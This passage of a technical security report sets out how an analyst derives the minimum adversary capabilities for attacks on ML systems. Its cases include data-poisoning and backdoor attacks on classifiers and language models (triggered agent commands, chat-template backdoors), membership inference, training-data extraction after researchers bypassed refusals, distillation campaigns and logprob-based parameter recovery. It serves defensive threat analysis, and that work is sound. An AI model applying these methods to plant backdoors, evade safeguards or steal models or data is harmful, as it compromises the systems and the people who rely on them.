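Translating the other way also loses information. Source code is not one of the eight asset types, so an analyst has to record a tampered training program by its effect on the parameters. The entry then looks the same as one for poisoned data, although the two need different fixes. "Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker, and it is lost unless the analyst lists labels separately from the emails they describe.

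Some of an adversary's knowledge comes from outside the defender's assets. Vassilev and colleagues count an attacker as gray-box if the attacker has data with the same statistical distribution as the training data. A spammer could collect a million ordinary emails, train a substitute filter and test messages on it before sending any to the real one. None of the nine capabilities describes this well. "Indirectly inspect" is the closest, but the spammer has exploited no weakness in the company's storage or software, and the company cannot prevent this by restricting access to its own data.

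## How an attack's minimum requirements are worked out

For each known attack, the defender compares the adversary footprint with a list of attack requirements: the assets the adversary must reach, and the capability needed over each. The list gives the minimum capability, the weakest one with which the attack still works if the adversary meets the other requirements. The worked example that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give follows five steps:

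1. Fix the adversary's goal.
2. List the assets the adversary must reach to achieve it.
3. For each asset, collect the known techniques for compromising it.
4. Note the capability that each technique uses.
5. Keep the weakest capability that is enough.

None of these steps involves a particular product, so a company can reuse the result for everything it makes. But the result depends on what researchers have found so far. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that people who get an old attack to work with weaker access tend to publish it as a new attack. An analyst therefore has to watch for such papers and lower the recorded minimum when one appears.

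### A backdoor in an advertisement filter

The example is an image classifier that screens online advertisements and blocks those that promote, for example, racism or political extremism. The adversary wants to get such advertisements past the classifier. They choose a trigger, which could be visual noise too faint for people to notice, and try to make the classifier treat any image containing the trigger as harmless.

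This goal involves two assets. Some of the training images labelled "benign" must contain the trigger, so that the classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label. The prohibited advertisements must also contain the trigger when the adversary submits them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues collect four techniques for the training data.

| Where the adversary tampers | Conditions | Capability over the training data |
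|---|---|---|
| A public dataset that the victim downloads | The changes must escape notice, and the victim must choose this dataset | Make limited changes |
| The victim's collection systems or storage | The changes must escape notice, and they last until someone restores an older version | Make limited changes |
| Data in use, for example in augmentation software | Hardly anyone reviews these images, and the stored copies stay clean | Make arbitrary changes |
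| The collection or retraining process, which takes in the adversary's benign-looking images | The images must get through labelling | Contribute |

The weakest capability is easy to choose here, because "make arbitrary changes" implies "make limited changes", which implies "contribute". Contributing images does not require breaking into any of the victim's systems. Nothing weaker seems to be enough, because an adversary does not put a trigger in the dataset by reading it, monitoring its use, deleting images or altering the rules for discarding them.

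This result needs evidence that an adversary can succeed by contributing data alone. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) provided it for face recognition, with an adversary who knew nothing about the model or the existing data and added only about 50 images. The adversary in *Wicked Oddities* (2024) has even less freedom, because they supply images for a single category, cannot see other suppliers' data and leave the labels unchanged. *SCR* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned images, still assumes this kind of adversary, a malicious data contributor with no control over the model or its training.

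For the inputs, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the minimum as "make limited changes", because the adversary adds the trigger and leaves the rest of the advertisement unchanged. They do not derive this requirement step by step, and it may be slightly too strong. If the platform printed a sponsor's logo on other companies' advertisements, the sponsor could place a trigger in all of them without being able to read or edit them, so "contribute" might be enough. The difference does not matter for ordinary advertisers, who have full control over their own images.

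### Weaker and stronger adversaries

The adversary needs access to both assets. They need the training data to teach the filter to respond to the trigger, and the inputs to present that trigger. If the platform refuses to sell them advertising space, for instance, they may plant a backdoor but cannot use it.

An adversary with only one kind of access may still be able to carry out a different attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) note in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that some patterns fool a model that nobody has tampered with. An adversary using such a pattern needs access only to the inputs, but this attack is evasion, which is listed separately. An adversary with access only to the training data might make the filter less accurate in general.

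Removing requirements one at a time also shows when some are unnecessary. In their case study of the agent that writes Rust programs, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues require both influence over the code-writing model and write access to the project's list of packages. But influencing the model is only one way to change that list, and an intruder who could edit it directly would not need the model. The table summarising the attack omits influence over the model.

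Stronger capabilities allow more powerful versions of the backdoor attack. An adversary who can edit stored images can put the trigger into examples that the company already trusts, and the change will affect every model later trained on them. One who tampers with images during augmentation can use a conspicuous trigger. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversaries who cannot change the labels typically need more poisoned examples. These stronger capabilities do not change the attack's minimum requirement. Someone who can edit the dataset also meets it, although they would probably have to adapt the technique.

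The finished entry also records that the adversary gains influence over the filter's verdict. This influence is narrow because the adversary can only change the verdict to "benign", and only for images with the trigger.

### Other ways to plant the backdoor

Vassilev and colleagues say that a backdoor requires control of both training and testing data. This can apply only to backdoors planted through data, since an adversary can also plant one through source code. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's more general version of the usual requirement, the adversary has to change both the model and the input.

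An attack can therefore have several alternative sets of requirements. The adversary has to meet every requirement in a set, but any one set will do. Security researchers have a standard way to describe this, the attack tree, a diagram with the adversary's goal at the top and the possible steps below it, joined by "and" or "or". In an example from *How hard can it be?* (2024), an intruder can get into a network by exploiting either of two software flaws, or by obtaining valid credentials and connecting through a virtual private network (VPN). This gives three minimal attacks:

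{flaw 1}, {flaw 2}, {credentials, VPN}

An attack is minimal if no smaller part of it achieves the goal. Exploiting flaw 1 is enough to succeed, so an attack that also includes stealing credentials is not minimal. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) describes the minimal attacks as the terms that remain when an analyst writes the whole tree as the simplest possible "or" of "ands". Every successful attack contains at least one minimal attack, so an analyst needs to list only the minimal ones.

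A set of requirements is minimal if it is enough for the attack, and if removing any requirement or replacing it with a weaker one would make the attack fail. The test includes weaker requirements because capabilities have degrees, whereas the adversary in an attack tree either takes a step or does not. One set is weaker than another if everyone who meets the stronger set also meets the weaker one, but not the reverse.

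For the advertisement filter, the literature supports at least four sets.

| Route | Needed to plant the backdoor | Needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (D) | Contribute to the dataset | Make limited changes to inputs |
| Training code (C) | Make limited changes to the code | Make limited changes to inputs |
| Model design (H) | Make limited changes to the hyperparameters that set the architecture | Make limited changes to inputs |
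| Stored parameters (P) | Inspect the parameters and make limited changes to them | Make limited changes to inputs |

If I stands for the access to inputs, the whole requirement is:

(D and I) or (C and I) or (H and I) or (P and I)

The code route comes from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, whose adversary tampers with one part of the training program without ever seeing the training data, the training run or the finished model. The design route comes from Vassilev and colleagues, who describe backdoors in a model's architecture as a danger when a company outsources its training. Code is not among the eight asset types, so the analyst has to add it.

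*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) demonstrated the parameter route by editing trained models. The adversary does not need the original training data, only a few similar examples from public sources. The edits affect only some of the parameters, so "make limited changes" is enough to cover them. The set also lists "inspect" because the adversary has full knowledge of the model, and "make limited changes" implies only partial inspection. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, warns that attacks on parameters may leave no clear trace in the training data, where a defender might look for them.

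The analyst has to keep all four sets of requirements in the table because none is weaker than another. Imagine four people who can all submit advertisements. A customer can also add images to the dataset but has no access to the code, design or parameters. A volunteer maintains a software library used in training but never handles the company's data or models. A consultant chooses the model's layers and does nothing else. A stranger downloads the finished filter, alters it and publishes the altered copy for others to use. Each can plant the backdoor by one route but doesn't meet the requirements of the other three.

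The boundary between code and data is the least clear. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious code creates its own poisoned examples during training. An analyst who counted data in use as part of the dataset could say that the volunteer contributes to the dataset, and the code route would then no longer be minimal. The code route is still worth listing separately because checking the stored images would not reveal the tampering.

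Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list only one route to a backdoor, through the training data, and their matching procedure requires an adversary to meet every requirement in an entry. A company that downloads a finished filter and does no training might therefore record that a stranger could have altered the parameters, yet conclude that a backdoor is out of scope because nobody can contribute to a training dataset. Giving each alternative set of requirements its own entry would solve this without changing the procedure.

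Merging the four sets into one that requires "influence" over the parameters would make the requirement too weak. Every route provides such influence, but so does deleting training images at random, which would not plant the adversary's trigger. The opposite mistake is to add unnecessary requirements. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the standard adversary as controlling the training data, the training process, or both. Control of both is sufficient, but it is not a minimal set.

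In federated learning, a participant can also plant a backdoor by contributing malicious updates to the shared model. Updates belong to the same asset type as stored parameters, and "contribute" is weaker than "make limited changes", so this route would appear to replace the one through stored parameters. The analyst should therefore list updates as a separate asset. Otherwise, anyone who can blindly corrupt a few stored parameters would seem able to plant a backdoor, even in a filter trained on one company's servers.

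Some language models come with a chat template, a file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an adversary who alters this template in a copy of a published model and leaves the parameters unchanged. According to the paper, the adversary only needs to be able to publish on a platform from which victims download models. The template is the asset the adversary can change, but the attack also depends on a victim choosing the altered copy.

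The adversary's goal can also change the requirements. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe "semantic" backdoors, whose triggers already occur in ordinary inputs. In their example, a model classifies every review that mentions a certain name as positive, and the adversary does not have to touch the reviews. An adversary who wanted the filter to pass every advertisement showing a particular party's emblem could leave the party's supporters to submit them, and would need access only to the training code. An adversary who wanted it to pass prohibited advertisements of their own choosing would also need access to the inputs. An analyst should record these as two attacks, because a single entry for "backdoor" would give the wrong requirements for one of them.

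### Access, budget, skill and knowledge

A minimum capability is the least access that an attack needs. It does not measure how much data, money or expertise the adversary must have. Chen and colleagues treat access and quantity as separate conditions in their study. The adversary cannot see the training data, and can add only a few images. A customer who can submit one image a year has the same "contribute" capability as one who can submit thousands, but a much lower chance of planting a backdoor.

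The amount of data an adversary can alter can decide whether an attack is practical. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six attacks they examined were relevant to systems in use, but research on poisoning and backdoors often assumed that the adversary could alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. In their example, an adversary can reach 1 per cent of a company's data, while most academic attacks need more. An analyst should therefore record the amount of data an attack needs as a separate figure beside the capability.

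Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that the advertisement attack fails if the adversary is not allowed to buy advertising space or cannot afford it. This blurs the distinction between lacking access and lacking money, because only the ban removes the adversary's access to the inputs. If the price is too high, a richer adversary could still buy the space, and so could the same adversary after a discount.

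MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2023) for CAPEC, a general catalogue of attack patterns, also has separate fields for the conditions an attack depends on, the skills it takes and the resources it uses, such as computing time. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) explains how analysts can use attack trees to work out the minimal attacks and then calculate the time, cost or skill for each. The route that needs the least access can take longer than others. An adversary needs little access to contribute images to a dataset, but might have to submit them for months, whereas someone who already had the model's parameters could finish sooner.

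Knowledge of the model is harder to classify. If an attack requires the adversary to know the victim's parameters, the analyst should record "inspect" over the parameters, because the defender can protect them. More general knowledge belongs in a note. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's adversary knows the model's task, the general kind of data and the architectures the victim might use, and anyone could guess much of this from the product.

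Analysts who take requirements from published tables can easily record more than an attack needs. Grosse and colleagues separate what an attacker knows from what an attacker can change, and they state that backdoor attacks require knowledge of the training data. An analyst who translated this directly would record "inspect" or "partially inspect" over the dataset, and would wrongly rule out the attack for the customer who can only submit images to the advertisement filter. Chen and colleagues had planted backdoors without that knowledge six years earlier, so the minimum should come from their experiment.

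## Capabilities over training data

An adversary who cannot read a training dataset can still learn about its contents by using the model trained on it. This capability, "indirectly inspect", allows membership inference and training-data extraction, in which the adversary gets the model to reproduce the data. An adversary who can add to the data can plant a backdoor, and one who can alter existing records has more ways to do so.

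### Indirectly inspect: membership inference

A classifier tends to be more confident about examples from its training data than about new ones. Early membership inference attacks relied on this, so the adversary needed to see the model's confidence scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needs only the label. The adversary estimates the model's confidence from how much they can alter a record before its label changes. If a spam filter still blocks a message after the adversary has changed many of its words, the filter was probably confident about it, which suggests that the message was in the training data.

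An even simpler attack is to guess that any record the model gets wrong was not in the training data. When half of the records tested are from the training data, the accuracy of this guess is

1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data)/2

An attacker can guess that an example was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. If the model is right about every training example and 80 per cent of new ones, this guess is right 60 per cent of the time on an equal mix of the two. Choquette-Choo and colleagues consistently beat this baseline, and their best attacks did at least as well as an attack that used the full confidence scores. Their attacks also defeated defences that disguise the scores but leave the labels unchanged. An attacker therefore needs only the labels, and a company can no longer rule out the attack by hiding the scores.

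The models in these experiments were small and fitted their training data much better than new data, which makes membership easier to detect. The attacks could also take thousands of queries per record. *OSLO* (2024) reports that label-only attacks struggle to identify many members without also misclassifying non-members as members.

Membership inference attacks are weaker against large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC was below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

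Many other results are hard to interpret because researchers took the members and non-members from different periods or sources, so an attack can succeed by recognising the topic or the date. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by controlling the training data. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair went into the training data. They then repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The original model, whose training was identical except for those documents, served as a comparison.

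Even with this ideal comparison, which no real adversary would have, a single document that the model had been trained on once was hard to identify. The AUC was 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-members, the basic attack identified only 3.8 per cent of members. A refined score and separate thresholds for each type of document raised this to 31.4 per cent. Attacks without a comparison model performed close to chance.

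Collections of documents were much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. An adversary who retrained the model from its public recipe would need 14 pairs. Repeated documents were also easier to detect, and the attack caught most members once the model had seen them four to eight times. A newspaper's archive is therefore more exposed than a single article, and an article that appears on many websites is more exposed than one that appears once. These figures come from only one fairly small model.

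Banaei and colleagues' adversary also needs the probability that the model assigned to each token, the word or part of a word that a language model handles as a unit. Many commercial services hide these probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that uses only the generated text and performs as well as advanced attacks that use the probabilities. That result is less impressive if the advanced attacks are close to guessing. Text alone may be enough in principle for membership inference against large language models, but there is little evidence that it works well.

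### Indirectly inspect: extraction

Extraction has worked on large commercial models using only their text output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening words of a book, asked them to continue it exactly, and kept asking for more. They measured how much of the book appeared nearly word for word in long passages of the output. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After bypassing the safeguards, the researchers recovered 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1.

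These are the best results for an exceptionally famous book. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10 per cent or less. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. An adversary who wanted an unknown company's private emails would not have the opening words to start from. Still, successful extraction changes the adversary's capability from "indirectly inspect" to "partially inspect", because the adversary reads part of the training data.

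A model can output a passage verbatim without having memorised it, because some passages, such as standard legal notices, are predictable enough to complete without having seen them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore proposes counting a text as extracted only if the model was more likely to produce it than similar text from outside the training data would suggest. This objection is weaker for the long passages that Ahmed and colleagues counted than for short ones.

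An adversary who can also influence the model's parameters may be able to extract more. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into full prose, and the models then reproduced passages from books by different authors. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that the relevant text in such a test is what the model memorised in earlier training, not what the customer supplied. A defender who offers fine-tuning should therefore consider what it could reveal about the original training data.

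### Contribute: poisoning through the public web

Developers train most large models on data from the web, where anyone can publish. The hard part for an adversary is getting a particular page into a particular dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to do this. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses.

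Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for 60 dollars. To test whether this was enough to affect a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model on it. Their attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. They also bought some expired domains and, over six months, recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

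The buyer of a domain can supply images but cannot change the captions or anyone else's images. For a company downloading the dataset for the first time, this capability counts as "contribute". Compared with the version the maintainers originally collected, it counts as "make limited changes", because the buyer has replaced existing images. Both descriptions fit, so the analyst should record the stronger one.

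#### A nearly constant number of documents

Researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models were harder to attack because they train on more data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran each set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

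Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. The adversary would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to reach the 0.1 per cent that earlier work had assumed.

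The pattern also held in smaller experiments. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

The study supports measuring poison by the number of documents, but 250 is not a universal threshold. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers could measure it straight after the main training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. The largest model they tested was also small by commercial standards.

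The result also does not apply to every kind of poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied the loss of general quality, which an adversary might want to cause to sabotage a competitor. They found that this loss grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data, so an adversary who wants to make a large model worse at everything cannot rely on a few hundred documents.

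#### Getting past the filters, and past later training

Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data, but a real adversary would first have to get them through the developer's collection and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a comment posted on a web page is to get through, based on a simulation of the process on archived pages.

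| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering by language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At this rate, an adversary would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the dataset. That is a lot for a person but feasible for automated software. The estimate may be too high, since some websites block automated posting. Advertisements did not work, because their content does not appear in the plain text that developers extract.

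Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the output of their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured that company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model's did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to 2.6 points. It removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones.

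Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They trained three models from scratch, then used only clean data to train them further into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the adversary chose. Its trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could easily occur in ordinary work at that company.

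With 0.1 per cent of the training text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest model. The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a technical note stating that a certain path calls for a certain command. Imitation conversations in which an assistant ran the command were much less effective, reaching 3.2 per cent in the largest model.

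The two studies differ too much to show whether larger models are generally safer. Graf and colleagues measured a mild preference, while Hu and colleagues measured whether a fixed command appeared at least once in many attempts. Both show that an attack's success before the later training poorly predicts its success afterward.

Hu and colleagues' 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When they used 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command for only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow. It does suggest that making a finished agent take a harmful action requires more poisoned documents than making a raw model produce gibberish.

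The file path trigger resembles Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's semantic triggers. Victims supply it themselves, so the adversary needs only the "contribute" capability over the training data, but cannot control when the backdoor operates. With a rare string as the trigger, the adversary also needs access to something the agent reads.

### Make limited changes: editing existing records

An adversary who can change existing training data can corrupt the correct examples that would counteract the poisoned ones. A customer who wants the spam filter to accept fake invoices can add examples labelled "not spam", but the correctly labelled fake invoices remain in the dataset. An intruder who can edit stored records can relabel those as well.

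Anyone can gain this capability over Wikipedia for a few minutes at a time. Moderators usually reverse malicious edits quickly, but many developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Carlini and colleagues found that the software that makes the English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a predictable order. An adversary could estimate when the software would reach an article and edit the text just beforehand. Moderators would correct the live article, but the false text would stay in the snapshot. Souly and colleagues report that Carlini's team estimated an adversary could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text in this way.

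Private data can be vulnerable before it reaches the main store. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a camera that saves images locally and later sends them to a server. An adversary could alter the scene in front of the camera, exploit a flaw in its software, or change the saved files before the camera sends them. These changes are limited because the images still have to pass the company's later selection and processing. The adversary could also withhold data by disabling the camera.

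In clean-label poisoning, the adversary alters the examples but leaves their labels correct, so a reviewer who compares the two sees nothing wrong. The adversary does not strictly need access to existing records, since they can prepare such examples and contribute them. With editing access, they can hide the same alterations in examples from a trusted source. The buyer of expired domains described by Carlini and colleagues could not change the captions either, but the new images did not have to match them because nobody was checking.

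### Make arbitrary changes: tampering during training

An adversary who compromises a data augmentation library can make arbitrary, transient changes to training examples, because the library runs after the last review. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues base their account of this attack on how training software works, and do not measure how often it would succeed or go unnoticed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments with malicious training code make the danger plausible.

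A company could save and inspect a random sample of the augmented images. If the adversary altered one image in a hundred, a sample of 500 would contain at least one altered image 99.3 per cent of the time. If the adversary altered one in a million, the chance would be 0.05 per cent. Sampling can therefore catch frequent, obvious tampering, but is very unlikely to catch the small quantities of poison that Souly and colleagues found sufficient.

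### What each control removes

**Read-only access.** If a training program can only read the dataset, an intruder in that program cannot permanently change the stored data, but can still copy it or alter it on its way to the algorithm. Read-only access also does not protect against poisoning during collection.

**Integrity checks.** A dataset's maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Users can then reject any image that no longer matches its hash. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the images hosted there, but it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues found that 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed between its release and August 2022, and none of the changes they examined appeared malicious. Hashes do not help if the original image was already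 poisoned. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking snapshots of articles in random order, or delaying new edits until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

**Filtering.** Filters make it harder for an adversary to contribute training data but seldom make it impossible. Removing all comments from web pages would close the route that Graf and colleagues studied, but would also remove legitimate discussion. Rewriting the text with another model removed gibberish-style poison in their tests, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. Filters that look for the harmful behaviour can also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret responses to secret prompts although neither appeared in the training data. The altered text made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens.

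**Provenance records** show where each item came from and who handled it. A company can use them to exclude untrusted sources, which removes the "contribute" capability from the people behind those sources. The records also help the company find and delete related items after it discovers an attack. They cannot show that a trusted source is free of poison, and deleting poisoned items does not remove their effect from a model already trained on them.

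None of these controls stops an adversary from learning about the data through the model. Removing duplicates should help, because repeated documents are much easier to detect. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found only two defences that meaningfully protected against their attacks: strong regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model.

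| Attack | Minimum capability over training data | Other assets needed | What a stronger capability adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Indirectly inspect | The adversary's own inputs and the resulting outputs; output details for the best-tested attacks on language models | Someone who can inspect the data can look the record up |
| Extraction | Indirectly inspect | The adversary's own inputs and the resulting outputs | Someone who can partially inspect the data can copy that part without relying on what the model memorised |
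| General loss of quality | Contribute, in large amounts | None | Editing access lets the adversary damage good records as well as add bad ones |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | Contribute | Inputs, to present the trigger | Limited changes can hide the trigger in trusted records; arbitrary changes during training allow an obvious trigger |
| Backdoor with an ordinary trigger | Contribute | None, if victims supply the trigger | Editing access lets the adversary remove examples that contradict the poison |

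## Capabilities over models

A company can lock its training data away once training is over, but not the weights, because the computer that runs the model needs them for every answer. The other parts of a model last for different lengths of time. Activations usually last a fraction of a second while the model handles an input, although some servers store them for reuse. Updates exist only during training. Hyperparameters, which include the model's architecture, fit in a short file and stay useful to an adversary for as long as the model does.

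### Indirectly inspect: copying a model through its answers

A rival could try to copy the company's spam filter by sending it 100,000 emails, recording each classification and training a new filter on the results. The rival would not have to label any emails, because the company's filter would do it. This is distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". To distil a language model, an adversary asks it questions and trains the student to imitate its answers to them.

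To copy a skill from a model by distillation, an adversary needs to choose inputs that cover the skill and see the model's outputs. Every paying customer can do both, so a provider can't rule out distillation by restricting access unless it stops selling the model. It can still limit how much output any one customer collects.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes two goals of model stealing. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some set of tasks, while a faithful copy gives nearly the same output for every input. Distillation aims at accuracy. The student has its own parameters, and the adversary has read none of the teacher's, so "indirectly inspect" describes distillation correctly even when the copy is very good.

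In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
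| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies accessed it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and the responses served as training examples of reasoning.

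Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its post does not include the underlying records or measure how much the three companies' models improved. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the post to argue for controls on chip exports. The campaigns kept growing. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

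Older research suggested that this kind of copying was not worth much. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, cites a finding that imitation mostly transferred a model's style and seldom its knowledge or ability. Companies that run thousands of fake accounts to copy a model presumably expect to get more than its style.

#### Making the answers less useful

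Providers can also alter their models' outputs so that a student model trained on them learns less. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defences by training a 7-billion-parameter student on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter model. Paraphrasing the answers had almost no effect. Replacing 30 per cent of them with plausible wrong answers made the student slightly worse at conversation but not at mathematics or coding. Removing the reasoning and leaving only the final answer was the only defence with a large effect, and only in mathematics, where the student's score fell from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent. The student could still learn to code because a program contains most of the reasoning that produced it.

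Jiang's deliberately simple adversary trained on every answer as it arrived. A more careful one could discard wrong answers or ask each question several times. Many commercial providers already hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, but *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that student models trained on such summaries still gained substantial ability.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that whether a defence is judged broken can depend on how many queries the adversary can make, how many different prompts they have, and whether the interface lets them write the beginning of the model's answer. The first two are quantities, while the third is an extra capability over the input.

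Limiting how much data distillers can collect may work better than altering answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. Distillation would still be in scope, because collecting the remaining 1 to 10 per cent requires the same access.

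### Indirectly inspect: finding out the architecture

Response times can reveal how a provider built a model. Many servers store the activations from the beginning of a prompt so they can respond faster to the next prompt with the same beginning. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers that detected this practice at eight. The auditors used the timing to infer that one of OpenAI's embedding models has a "decoder-only" architecture, in which a token's activations do not depend on later tokens. In other designs, changing the end of a text also changes the activations at the beginning, so the server could not reuse them.

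The auditors never saw an activation, but they learned a hyperparameter by detecting only whether the server had reused one, which is the "monitor" capability. Zhou and colleagues also cite a tool that used text alone to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 per cent accuracy after eight questions. Identifying the version would help an adversary choose an attack suited to it.

Confidence scores reveal other details. Language models can return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only 20 logprobs from a single request to work out which number format a model used internally. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one. The number format is a minor secret, but the result shows that an interface can reveal settings its provider never meant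 to publish.

### Partially inspect: recovering the final layer

Carlini and colleagues went further and recovered actual parameters from commercial language models. Their attack exploits the last step of the computation. The model first reduces the prompt to a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, then multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden state

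A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden dimension, h. In a toy model with three tokens and h = 2, each prompt would produce three scores, but the scores for all prompts would lie on a single plane. Anyone who plotted enough of them would notice the plane and conclude that h was 2. Real models work the same way in more dimensions. An adversary collects the scores for more than h prompts in a table and finds h by counting the table's independent directions. The same calculation also recovers the output projection matrix, W, except for an unknown h × h matrix that multiplies it.

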